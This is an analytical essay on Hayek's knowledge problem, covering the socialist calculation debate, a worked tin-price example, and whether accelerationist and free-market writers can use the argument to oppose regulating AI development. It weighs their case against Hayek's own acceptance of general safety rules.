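# Hayek's knowledge problem as an argument against steering AI development

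## What is Hayek's knowledge problem, and how do prices answer it?

The knowledge problem is an argument by the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy according to a single plan. Hayek held that nobody can do this well, because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and no single person or office can assemble it. In a price system, market prices let people adjust to facts they do not themselves know, without anyone collecting those facts. The argument belongs to Hayek's larger idea of spontaneous order, meaning order that arises from many people's actions without a designer, as in a market or a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* recounts that this idea occupied him for six decades.

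Eighty years later, techno-optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen draw on Hayek in disputes over artificial intelligence. So do effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. Both groups use his argument to oppose steering, which means any deliberate public attempt to change the speed, direction or safety of AI development, from liability law to a pause. The disputes mainly concern the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Hayek was writing about tin, screws and half-empty ships. Whether his argument also applies to AI depends on exactly what it was, and he made it in reply to particular people.

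### Could a socialist economy do its sums?

After the First World War, socialists came to power in parts of central Europe with plans to take over industry. One of them, Otto Neurath, ran Munich's office for central economic planning in 1918 and 1919. He wanted "calculation in kind", in which planners would reckon directly in goods and labour, without money. Ludwig von Mises, an economist at the Austrian Chamber of Commerce, answered him in a 1920 article. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a history that sides with Mises, reduces the article to three steps. If the community owns every mine, factory and machine, there is no market in them. Without a market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce each one is. Without such prices, nobody can work out whether a way of making something is worth what it uses up.

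In a text included in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader*, Mises uses the example of a railway. A new line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machinery. Comparing the saving with the cost requires money prices, because hours of labour and tonnes of iron have no common unit. Engineering knowledge can't replace those prices. Boettke and colleagues point out that platinum may be technically the better metal for rails, but it takes relative prices to show that a railway should use steel. Mises thought that planners without prices would be guessing even if they had good intentions and complete technical information.

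The best-known reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange. In articles of 1936 and 1937, according to Econlib, he proposed a "market socialism" in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. Consumers would still choose what to buy, and workers would still choose their jobs. The board would order factory managers to charge the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and to produce at the scale where average cost is lowest. It would lower the price of goods whose stocks piled up and raise the price of goods whose stocks ran down. Lange expected this trial and error to arrive at the right prices without capitalists. The Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* quotes his suggestion, perhaps teasing, that a statue of Mises should stand in the great hall of the planning board, in thanks for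 making socialists face the problem.

By about 1950 most economists thought Lange had won the debate, partly because Soviet output figures, which later proved badly flawed, looked strong. Robert Heilbroner, an American socialist economist who had shared that view, wrote in 1990 that Mises had been right after all. Boettke and colleagues describe work since 2010 that reopens the debate, some of it on the grounds that computers have become faster.

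### Knowledge that nobody holds whole

Nearly everything people now cite Hayek for on this subject comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), written in the middle of that quarrel. Hayek began by conceding that if one mind knew everybody's preferences, every available resource and every technique, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. The solution is that the rate at which people would swap any two goods must be the same in all their uses. If a can-maker would give up two kilos of tin for a kilo of copper and a plumber would give up four, the metals are not yet in their best use, since both would gain if the plumber gave the can-maker three kilos of tin for a kilo of copper.

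Hayek said a society faces a different problem, because no one has all the starting facts. Economists call these facts "data", Latin for "things given", but they exist only as incomplete and often contradictory fragments of knowledge held by many people. He thought even economists who did not favor socialism often made the mistake of treating them as given. Joseph Schumpeter had argued that when consumers value finished goods, they thereby also value the machines and materials used to make them. Hayek replied that one fact implies another only to someone who knows both. The value of a machine also depends on how hard it is to supply, which shoppers don't know.

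Hayek framed the dispute as whether one authority should plan for the entire economic system or many people should plan separately, an arrangement he called competition. He did not present his argument as a case against planning as such. Everybody who runs a farm or a workshop plans. His definition of the dispute limits the argument. A law on boiler safety, for example, leaves almost all of those separate plans to the people who made them. Hayek set out his views on such laws elsewhere.

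Hayek also described a "halfway house" between the two arrangements, in which planning is handed over to organised industries, "in other words, monopoly". He remarked that many people talk about it and few like it when they see it, but he did not develop the point. *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge* (Bowles, 2022) does, arguing that the owners and managers of large firms face the same information problems that Hayek found in a socialist planner. For example, an employer does not know how hard an employee worked, and a bank does not know what a borrower will do with the loan. The knowledge problem therefore supports having many decision-makers, but does not automatically support whatever a private company decides. This matters for AI because there are only a few frontier labs.

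Hayek argued that which arrangement uses knowledge better depends on the kind of knowledge. Scientific knowledge is knowledge of general rules, and he allowed that a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position to command it, though someone must first solve the problem of choosing them. Local knowledge is what people know of their own circumstances of time and place, such as that a machine is standing idle, that a colleague has an unused skill, or that a warehouse has a surplus that could cover an interruption in supply. His examples of people who make a living from it are a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent, and a dealer who profits from price differences between towns. Hayek thought their knowledge just as useful as knowing a better technique, though educated opinion tends to look down on such people. He considered scientific knowledge only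 a small part of what an economy has to draw on.

Hayek spends only a couple of sentences on his concession to experts, but it limits his argument. The argument is strongest when a decision depends on local knowledge, and much weaker when it depends on general facts that specialists can learn and write down.

Hayek argued that people can't send their local knowledge to a central office because it is lost when it is turned into statistics. A statistician makes a total by treating unlike things as alike. A ministry's table might show two hundred tonnes of tin in stock, where a factory manager would see a hundred tonnes of the right grade across the road and a hundred of the wrong grade at the far end of the country. Totals also look far steadier than the events beneath them, and Hayek thought this misled economists into believing that little was happening. The flow of goods stays smooth because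 people adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver. Hayek held that economic problems arise only from change. If nothing ever changed, one plan could last for years and central planning would be much easier.

So the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions. Unlike the planner, he knows his own shop, but he knows very little beyond it, and what he should do depends on what is happening everywhere else.

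### Ten users of tin

Hayek uses tin to show how people cope with limited knowledge. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, tin users everywhere begin to economise, though hardly any of them know which happened. Hayek gave no figures, but some simple ones show how this works.

Suppose ten users each want one unit of tin a month. The first would pay at most 10 for it, the second 9, and so on down to the tenth, who would pay 1. Eight units are for sale. The price must settle between 2 and 3, the only range in which exactly eight people want to buy. If sellers asked 3.50, they would find seven buyers and one unit would go unsold. If the price were 1.50, nine people would want the eight units, and one of them would offer more.

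Now a mine closes and only six units arrive. Eight buyers want tin at the old price, so they bid the price up until it settles between 4 and 5. The two users who value tin at 4 and 3 drop out. Neither has heard about the mine, and each has only compared the price with what tin is worth to him.

Suppose instead that the mine stays open and two new buyers appear, who value a unit of tin at 12 and 11. The eight units now go to the eight highest of twelve bidders, and the price is again between 4 and 5.

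| What happened | Units for sale | Price settles between | Original users who get tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 2 and 3 | those at 10 down to 3 |
| A mine closes | 6 | 4 and 5 | those at 10 down to 5 |
| Two new users arrive | 8 | 4 and 5 | those at 10 down to 5 |

The original ten cannot tell the last two rows apart. This is why Hayek thought it so significant that the cause does not matter.

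After the mine closes, a planner has to take tin away from two of the eight users, who together valued their tin at 52. Cutting off the users who valued it at 4 and 3 brings the total down to 45, a loss of 7, and any of the other 27 possible pairs would lose more. A planner who knows only that there are eight users and six units, and picks two users at random, will lose 13 on average. To be sure of losing only 7, as the market does, he must know which two value tin least. If he asks, all eight have a reason to say they cannot do without it. A buyer in a market can exaggerate too, but then he has to pay. Bowles describes a price as combining a message about scarcity with a motive to act on it.

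The planner's list would also soon be out of date. Suppose the user at 4 makes cans and won't pay more for tin because above that price aluminium is the better buy. If the price of aluminium then rises by 2, he will pay up to 6 for tin. Now the user at 5 should drop out, and the price of tin moves to between 5 and 6. So the planner also needs to know about the change in aluminium and whatever made it scarce. Hayek described the effect of a tin shortage as spreading to the substitutes for tin, then to the substitutes for those, and to everything people make from any of them.

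Both of Hayek's causes affected the real tin market in 2026. Tin rose by more than 40 per cent in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *AI boom turns copper, aluminum and niche metals into 'compute metals'* (2026). The new use was solder and packaging for AI hardware. An AI server takes over four times as much tin as an ordinary one, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *三种小金属被AI算力逼到“断货”* (2026). Supply was also short. Mines in Myanmar's Wa State were back to only 40 or 50 per cent of their former output after a ban of almost three years, Indonesia was tightening its export quotas, and the Bisie mine in Congo, with 6 per cent of world supply, was slow to recover from a shutdown caused by fighting in 2025. Some small circuit-board makers stopped production. They were like the users at 4 and 3 in the example, and they didn't need to know anything about Wa State to decide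 to stop. On 5 November tin for delivery in three months fell to $45,985 a tonne in London, its lowest since April, according to a one-sentence item in the business daily 每日经济新闻, *伦敦金属交易所（LME）三个月期锡跌至45985美元/吨* (2026), which gives no reason for the fall.

Lange has an answer to the example of the ten users. His planning board would set a price instead of drawing up a list. It would start at 2.50, see the warehouse run out, and raise the price until the stock lasted the month, by which time the same two users would have dropped out. That works for one uniform metal and a patient board. To answer Lange, Hayek needs the points in the rest of his essay, that there are thousands of goods which differ by grade, place and week, and that somebody has to notice each change in time. Lange also wanted managers to charge their marginal cost, which assumes they know it, but somebody has to find out what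 the lowest cost is. Hayek observed that keeping costs down is a constant struggle that takes up much of a manager's energy, and that two plants with the same equipment can have very different costs.

Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people use less tin without an order from anyone. He claimed only that they move in the right direction, not that they reach the exact optimum, and he added that the price system works less well as prices grow more rigid.

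Money prices also leave out anything people don't exchange, as Mises had already pointed out in 1920. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except where the loss reduces tourism. Economists now call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. If the tin mine fouls a river, the ten users will not learn of it from a price of 2.50. Mises did not regard this as a serious objection, because he thought people who value beauty or health could weigh them directly against the money figures. He may be right, but somebody still has to do that weighing, because the price system does not.

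### Competition as a way of finding things out

In the tin example the ten valuations exist before anyone trades, and the only difficulty is that no one person knows them all. Hayek later took the stronger view that competition is a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused. He set this out in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English version of a lecture he gave at Kiel in 1968, where he remarks that nobody would hold a race if everyone knew the winner beforehand. Part of what competition has to establish is which things are goods and which are scarce, though textbooks take both as given. Prices show people where it is worth looking. Much of what a person knows is a knack for spotting opportunities, which he could not recite to a government agency and can use only once the market has shown him what people want.

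In the 1945 version of the argument, the user who would pay 4 knows his figure and the planner does not. In the 1968 version, he may not know it either. He has always bought tin, and he looks for an alternative only when the price passes 4, which is when he finds that aluminium will do. If he had been sent a questionnaire the month before, he would have given a wrong answer, even if he was honest.

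Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes the claim that markets use dispersed knowledge from the claim that they create new knowledge through innovation. Admirers of Hayek often confuse the two or interpret the first as if it included the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no truth about what a price should be until buyers and sellers deal with one another, so a planner has nothing to collect. Boettke and colleagues say much the same. Hayek was more cautious in 1945, when he thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the solution the market reaches. The distinction matters in practice because better ways of gathering information would weaken the first claim but not the second.

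Hayek acknowledged that the stronger claim is also harder to check. We cannot tell how many facts competition has missed unless we already know them, and in that case a test would be pointless. We can verify only that societies which rely on competition discover more than those which do not. He believed the history of civilisation settles this emphatically. It may well do so for whole societies, but it is weak evidence about any one industry or rule. He also admitted that the procedure is expensive and that it works by disappointing people, since those who guessed wrong lose by it. It also does not guarantee that the ends most people think important come first, so the user at 3 could be a hospital.

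In this lecture, Hayek argues that competition mostly discovers temporary, particular facts, such as who can supply what this month and at what cost. He contrasts this with science, where researchers look for general, permanent facts and have ample time to show their worth. He says he does not wish to discuss competition's role in technological progress there.

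## How do accelerationists use Hayek against steering AI?

The founding theory of effective accelerationism makes a case against steering that closely resembles Hayek's, although it never mentions him or uses the word "price". The theory is a list of bullet points from July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by two people who wrote as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then founded the computing start-up Extropic, according to Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. The thinkers named in the list include the physicist Jeremy England, the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher, and Nick Land, whose writing founded an earlier accelerationism. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes its case against steering in the language of control theory, the branch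 of engineering that deals with keeping a system such as an aircraft or a boiler on course.

### Hayek's argument as control theory

A controller has to observe a system, predict how it will respond, and act on it. Verdon and Bayeslord think governments do all three badly. Officials observe only part of society, and what they learn loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. If each of five layers of an organisation passed on 80 per cent of what mattered, only about a third would reach the top. Officials predict with "low-order" models, which roughly means assuming that twice the intervention has twice the effect, or at best allowing for a simple curve. When they act, corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Verdon and Bayeslord also go further than Hayek did in 1945, arguing that even complete surveillance would not make planning work, because any model simple enough for people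 to read is too simple for a society.

They also call society chaotic, which in mathematics means that tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. In a textbook example, a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.300 leads to 0.04, while 0.301 leads to 0.62. Someone who had measured the starting value to only two decimal places could not predict the result.

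The same example also shows a limit to the argument. If the 4 is changed to a 2, both starting points arrive at 0.5 within a few rounds, and someone could make that change without knowing the system's current state. So although chaos rules out guiding a system along a chosen path, it does not by itself rule out keeping the system within bounds. Societies have no single, clearly identified number to adjust, and a regulator may well change the wrong thing. But that is an objection to a particular rule, and it needs evidence about that rule.

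Verdon and Bayeslord also complain that control destroys variety. They cite Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each, the other half leave three, and offspring take after their parents. The average is two. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the type that leaves three, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. Verdon and Bayeslord argue that a regulator who makes companies and technologies all alike, to control them more easily, likewise removes the variation that selection works on.

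This is a good argument for experiment, but "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means only success at multiplying. A product that spreads at the expense of bystanders is fit in that sense. Verdon's argument that more variety leads to better lives also depends on his belief, which doesn't follow from the theorem, that the market rewards whatever is useful to civilisation in the long run.

In an online conversation with Bayeslord and Andreessen in early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recommended "local control loops", such as a company that notices a problem close to it and earns a reward for fixing it. This closely resembles Hayek's "man on the spot". Verdon used Covid as his example. China made one early bet for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and, he said, found a good balance between caution and growth much faster.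 But the states were governments closing and reopening businesses, not a market, so the example, if it works, supports having many governments that steer separately and learn from one another.

Bayeslord thought it was hubris to believe that anyone could write rules to control such a complex system. He was arguing against a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he paraphrased as recommending a world government with predictive policing. His objection also depended on the time scale. He said that controlling things for tomorrow might be a little easier, and for next week perhaps all right, but that the idea was laughable over thousands or millions of years. His objection therefore applies less to a rule about testing next year's models.

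The two founders originally directed the argument at concentrated private control of AI as well as government control. Verdon complained that the search for better AI was restricted to "200 researchers in SF" and wanted to open it to millions of users. He also accused OpenAI of wanting top-down design.

### Andreessen adds the name

Andreessen (2023) brought in Hayek himself in October 2023, with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. It ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" that includes Hayek, Mises and Israel Kirzner, another Austrian-school economist, as well as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. On markets, Andreessen writes that prices encode information about supply and demand, that the market is a "discovery machine", and that Hayek's Knowledge Problem defeats any centralised economic system. He claims that "all actual information is on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer, while the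 centre "knows nothing".

That is a fair summary of Hayek apart from the words "all" and "nothing", which leave no room for his concession to scientific experts.

Andreessen applies the Knowledge Problem to production and consumption, not directly to AI. He argues separately that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cause deaths. He links the two only in his lists of what techno-optimists believe in and who their enemies are. The beliefs include "local knowledge", which he contrasts with "playing God". The enemies include central planning alongside "risk management", "trust and safety" and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until there is good reason to think it safe. Readers have to infer that testing an AI model for dangerous abilities repeats the mistake of a Soviet ministry. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True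 Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and concluded that Andreessen had written a creed more than a political manifesto. That seems right, so the reasoning for applying Hayek to AI has to come from elsewhere.

### The argument in four steps

Policy writers have supplied much of it since. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. The knowledge needed to direct AI well is dispersed among many people, and some of it will not exist until people try things out.
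2. Markets can use and create this knowledge, and public authorities cannot.
3. An authority that acts without this knowledge does worse than no authority.
4. Therefore governments should not steer AI.

The Brazilian lawyer Rodrigo Saraiva Marinho argues that the knowledge needed to make and use AI is dispersed. His *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("the fatal conceit of regulating AI", 2025) replies to *Harms of AI*, in which the economist Daron Acemoglu called for specialised agencies, safety standards and limits on high-risk uses. Marinho borrows from Leonard Read's 1958 essay, which argues that no single person knows how to make a pencil, and applies the idea to AI's supply chain. AI needs lithium from Chile, Australia and Argentina, cobalt mostly from Congo, and advanced chips mostly from Taiwan. Its data centres need sites with the right power supply and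 climate. Somebody who understands hospitals or cars then has to fit the software to them.

Nobody holds all of that knowledge, and a ministry that tried to produce AI by decree would surely fail. But Acemoglu does not propose that the government run the cobalt mines. An inspector who checks whether a finished model helps people build a weapon has to know about models and weapons, but not about lithium.

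In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) offers a better defence of the premise by asking what legislators would need to know to write a rule. To regulate self-driving cars, for example, they would need scientific knowledge of sensors and algorithms, which they could in theory collect. They would also need to know how drivers in each town treat the traffic rules, what the local roads and weather are like, and how much safety each person would give up for convenience. He thinks this second kind of knowledge is out of reach even in principle, because people often don't have it until they must decide, which is Hayek's 1968 argument applied to legislation. When Dickinson recently bought a house, neither he nor anyone else could have said how much fire insurance he wanted until he chose it.

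Hayek's argument works well where people differ in their circumstances and tastes and can each make their own choice. Its implications are less clear for a danger that would fall on everyone at once, where the relevant facts may be general ones about what a model can do. If only a few frontier labs and testing institutes know about the risks of the most capable models, that knowledge is not scattered in the way Hayek described.

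Other writers hold that nobody has the knowledge at all. The Adam Smith Institute's post *We can't regulate if we don't know*, a response to President Biden's call for new AI laws, argues that consumers, developers and officials are all ignorant of what AI will be useful for and what might go wrong, and that only experiment can reveal it. Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, similarly writes in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* (2026) that AI's most important capabilities and dangers often remain unknown until they emerge through use. This claim differs from Marinho's, because a market can use scattered knowledge but can't pass on what nobody knows. This version of the argument depends entirely on the experiments, including who bears the harm when one goes wrong.

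**Can markets use knowledge that authorities can't?** The fullest account of how a market would restrain AI is in The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, which calls Hayek's argument "decisive" for AI. It argues that users send billions of queries and make millions of corrections, and that when a product misleads or harms someone, the company patches it, withdraws it or loses customers long before a federal board could gather the facts. It gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who becomes obsessed with an AI character and suffers for it. An outcry follows, every user decides whether to stay, and the company must respond or go out of business.

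Here the teenager is harmed before anyone corrects anything, and the news spreads through public outrage rather than through prices. The process also relies on the author's claim that AI's errors "become visible instantly". That's often true of rude or stupid answers, but if a fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account, she may never learn which model he used, and she has no subscription to cancel.

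Marinho fills some of this gap with contracts and with civil and criminal liability, which he counts as market mechanisms. Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but judges and juries decide what counts as negligence, so liability still relies partly on an authority. For the gravest risks, the first half of the premise depends on whether market prices carry any information about a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and on whether liability or insurance could add it. The second half, about authorities, might fail if AI let governments gather and use far more knowledge than before. Dickinson rejects this possibility, holding that no legislature could obtain the relevant knowledge "however advanced its AI", since much of it does not exist to be collected.

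Not knowing whether a regulation will do more good than harm isn't enough to show that inaction is better. Dickinson asks whether having fewer deceptive deepfake advertisements is worth losing the political parodies that people will now be afraid to make, and he answers that no one knows. If so, no one knows whether leaving deepfakes alone is better either. He needs a reason to think that official mistakes are worse than private ones.

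Dickinson makes two arguments. The first is that legal mistakes last. Legislatures rarely repeal statutes, and agencies avoid revising rules because the process is slow and legally risky, a problem lawyers call ossification. A firm that guesses wrong loses customers, but when a legislature guesses wrong, Dickinson writes, "Error becomes law." The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation. Officials who lack knowledge turn to the companies that have it, and those companies recommend rules that they already satisfy and that smaller rivals can't afford. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy act, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying partly on wording from lobbyists.

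An article in The Daily Economy points out that people blame officials for disasters but never for the medicine or the company that failed to appear. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* concedes that some fears about AI may prove valid, but warns that regulation weakens the market forces that would normally deal with problems nobody anticipated. In 2025 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, recommended "strategic forbearance" to the White House science office. It reasoned that waiting has option value, because a government that applies existing law while it gathers evidence can still regulate later, but may be unable to reverse the harm from a bad rule. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), a Cato Institute paper, bases its argument on what people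 give up when states regulate AI, so the argument could hold even if Hayek was wrong.

These are serious reasons, and the capture argument applies strongly to an industry with so few leading firms. The historical evidence is weaker. Marinho's main case is Brazil's informatics law of the 1980s, which reserved the computer market for domestic firms and left their customers with obsolete machines. That is evidence about protectionism and has little bearing on safety tests. Dickinson cites alcohol research, which after a century has not established whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, but governments did not have to settle that question before setting a blood-alcohol limit for drivers. The Daily Economy article even remarks that governments have regulated nuclear weapons well for three-quarters of a century.

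The comparison also assumes that the market will correct its own mistakes, which requires that a firm that guesses wrong and its customers both survive the mistake, so that the customers can leave. The most important test of this premise is probably whether it holds for irreversible harm. ICLE's option-value argument, for instance, supports adopting a rule if the harm is harder to undo than the rule. Anyone who asserts that unsteered AI will turn out better is also forecasting the behavior of a complex system, so Hayek's warning against pretended knowledge may apply to accelerationists too.

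### From planning an economy to limiting one technology

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises concern *directing* AI, but the conclusion forbids *steering* it, which includes much milder things. The error is clearest in a summary of a second article by Depp, ICLE's *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*. The summary says government cannot regulate AI effectively because regulators lack the knowledge "to determine what AI should become". They probably do lack it, but a regulator can forbid a few things without deciding what AI should become, much as a speed limit doesn't tell drivers where to go. Acemoglu (2023) complains about the same leap, writing that Hayek's arguments served for decades as the basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation.

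To close the gap, an accelerationist would have to show that setting a limit takes the same dispersed knowledge as drawing up a plan. That's plausible for some limits. Dickinson argues that laws against "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into choices, may lead a designer to drop a helpful new layout for fear of an aggressive agency. Only experiments with users could show which layouts are good. But requiring labs to report serious accidents seems to take much less local knowledge. Accelerationists therefore have to make this argument separately for each way of steering AI, and Hayek's own views on general rules and safety regulation also matter.

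Most of these writers do not in fact reach the fourth step.

| Author | Knowledge is dispersed | Markets use it, authorities cannot | Acting without it is worse | Public action still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon and Bayeslord | Argued from partial observation | Argued from competition, without prices | Argued from lost variety | Unclear; they object to "over-regulating" |
| Andreessen | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted of central planning | None mentioned for AI |
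| Marinho | Argued from the supply chain | Argued from reputation, contracts and competition | Argued from past regulation | Liability after harm |
| The Daily Economy | Argued from the number of users | Argued from their feedback | Argued from unseen losses | Rules on weapons and crime; courts |
| Depp | Argued from unknown uses and dangers | Argued from market discipline | Argued from political incentives | None mentioned |
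| Dickinson | Argued from circumstances and tastes | Argued briefly, from decentralised discovery | Argued from ossification and capture | General law, with rare and modest changes |

Only Depp clearly asserts that no government can regulate AI effectively. Marinho, Dickinson and the Daily Economy piece all rely on liability law, which is a form of steering. The Adam Smith Institute piece keeps the general rules against killing, poisoning and libel. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Adam Thierer, one of the best-known defenders of "permissionless innovation", would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted law for specific abuses. Someone has to judge which threats meet that standard, so Thierer's exception makes sense only if public authorities can sometimes know enough to act.

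These writers mainly oppose laws written specifically for AI before harm has occurred. Dickinson gives the best reason for preferring courts. A judge sees one dispute at a time, with the facts in front of her, and applies principles of fraud or negligence that are older than the technology, so she needs far less foresight than a legislator. But she usually acts only after somebody has been hurt, and her judgment is useful only if there is still a defendant who can pay damages.

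One can also accept Hayek's view of knowledge and still want regulators to act in advance. The economist Lynne Kiesling and the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee take this position on regulation in general in *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* (Notice & Comment, 2026). They accept that knowledge is dispersed and that some of what a regulator needs to know, such as how firms will respond to a rule, does not exist when she writes the rule. They conclude that she should act provisionally, with pilot schemes, scheduled reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Their example is charging stations for electric cars. California divided the work between utilities and private firms, Texas largely kept utilities out, and Florida let utilities build networks at their customers' expense, then reversed itself by statute in 2024 after complaints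 about competition.

The Daily Economy article also praises the states as laboratories, but ends by asking Congress to stop them from restricting the training or deployment of AI. That would be one central decision for the whole country, and it would end the states' experiments with such rules. Dickinson has a better answer to Kiesling and Lee. He argues that real agencies rarely revise their rules as readily as Florida's legislature did. If he's right, a sunset clause matters a good deal, because it removes a rule even if nobody repeals it.

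## What did Hayek say about rules, safety regulation and technology?

Hayek thought the knowledge problem left plenty of room for safety regulation. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) rejected "laissez faire" as a misleading name for what liberals (people who favour free markets and limited government) believe. He wrote that every state has to act and that whatever it does interferes with something, so he cared about how it acts. Many readers have taken him for an opponent of regulation in general because he attacked central planning so fiercely in the same book. It came out a year before his essay on tin and prices, so he accepted regulation and held his view of the knowledge problem at the same time.

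### Poisons, working hours and smoke

Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that he was criticising only planning meant to replace competition. He said the state needed to plan a legal framework in which competition works well. He did not think existing law provided one, and he saw strong arguments that flaws in patent and company law had destroyed competition in many fields.

Competition, as Hayek describes it, needs people to be free to buy and sell at any price they can agree on, and every trade to be open to newcomers on equal terms. If a government controls prices or quantities, prices stop reflecting changes in people's circumstances and no longer guide anyone reliably. But he called laws about *methods* of production "fully compatible" with competition, as long as they affect all producers equally and are not a disguised way of controlling prices or quantities. His examples are a ban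 on certain poisonous substances, special precautions in using them, limits on working hours, and rules on sanitation. Such laws raise production costs, but they may be well worth it. He says the only question is whether their advantages are greater than their costs to society.

The example of the ten tin users shows why he drew the line there. Eight units are for sale, and the price settles between 2 and 3. Suppose a health law forbids tin in toys, and the toymaker is the user who would have paid 7. He drops out, the price falls to between 1 and 2, and the spare unit goes to the user who values it at 2, without anyone having to decide where it should go. The law has cost 5, the difference in value between the use it stopped and the use that replaced it.

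Suppose that instead of passing the health law, the government caps the price at 1.50. Nine users want the eight units, so an official has to turn one away. The official should turn away the user who values a unit least, at 2. An official who doesn't know the users' values and picks at random will turn away a use worth 6 on average. Hayek (1960) makes the general point in *The Constitution of Liberty* that a free economy can adapt to almost any general prohibition, provided that prices can still adjust.

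Hayek also describes where competition fails. Competition depends on owners benefiting from all the good their property does and paying for all the damage it does to others, and this is not always possible. For example, nobody can charge each driver for the use of a signpost. A factory owner does not pay for the smoke and noise his neighbours put up with, and a landowner does not pay for some of the effects of felling a forest. Hayek writes that such cases need a substitute for the price mechanism, and he names direct regulation by authority. He adds that this is no reason to suppress competition where it does work.

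This passage is probably a bigger problem for accelerationists than the one about poisons. If AI does harm and nobody can make the company responsible pay for it, Hayek's praise of prices doesn't cover that harm. How much AI harm falls into this category, and whether liability law could make companies pay for it, are separate questions.

### What makes a rule acceptable?

Hayek argues that governments should follow the rule of law, by which he means that they must act according to rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how the government will use force and plan accordingly. A statute that lets a board do whatever it likes makes everything the board does legal, but it violates the rule of law. A general rule is a law announced in advance that applies equally to everyone and does not aim at particular people or outcomes. Hayek compares it to the Highway Code, which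 tells British drivers how to behave on the road but lets them choose where to go.

Hayek's economic case for general rules rests on the knowledge problem. To plan using their local knowledge, people must be able to predict what the state will do. An authority that decides how many pigs farmers should raise, or how many buses should run, can't follow a fixed rule, because the right number depends on conditions at the moment. A legislator who writes a general rule doesn't need to know those conditions. Hayek counts this ignorance as a merit, because legislators can't favour particular people if they don't know whom a rule will help.

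Dickinson points out that legislators cannot know the local conditions in which self-driving cars will operate. Hayek saw general rules as the tool for legislators who will never have such knowledge. This only partly answers Dickinson, because legislators still have to judge whether a rule is worth its cost.

Hayek therefore tests a measure in two stages. He first asks whether a free society can allow that kind of measure. If it can't, he rejects the measure, even if it is the only effective way to reach a good end. The table gives examples from his 1944 and 1960 books.

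| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | The Highway Code | A planning board that meets needs as they arise |
| Equal for all | A general ban on phosphorus matches | A licence that depends on "local need" |
| Open to courts | Destroying cattle to stop a disease, if a judge can check that it was necessary | A law putting the Board of Agriculture beyond challenge |
| Leaves prices and quantities free | Sanitary rules for factories | Price caps and production quotas |

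The case of the cattle shows how much administrative discretion (an official's power to decide case by case) Hayek would accept. Officials may also have to pull down houses to stop a fire, or close an infected well. A law cannot list every such situation in advance, but it can state its purpose, and an independent court can then decide whether the official's action was necessary to achieve it. In these examples officials act before the damage spreads, sometimes against people who have done nothing wrong. So Hayek did not think the state must always wait for harm and leave the remedy to lawsuits.

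Hayek denied that health and safety laws need to give officials wide discretion. He quoted a scholar of administrative law who had found, about thirty years earlier, that British factory legislation worked almost entirely through general rules. Officials had drafted many of those rules, and Hayek didn't object to that. He thought an agency that publishes its rules in advance and sticks to them is closer to the rule of law than a legislature that hands out vague powers. He also didn't require the rules to be the same across a whole country. Agency rules and differing state laws may both be unwise, but neither violates his principle.

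He was much more suspicious of licences. He ranked deciding who may enter a trade high among the things governments should not do, and he wondered whether even doctors need a licence, since the law could stop unqualified people from using the title. Yet he found it "both desirable and unobjectionable" to let only people who meet certain intellectual and moral standards sell poisons or firearms. His condition was that anyone who meets the published standards has a right to the licence and can go to court to get it.

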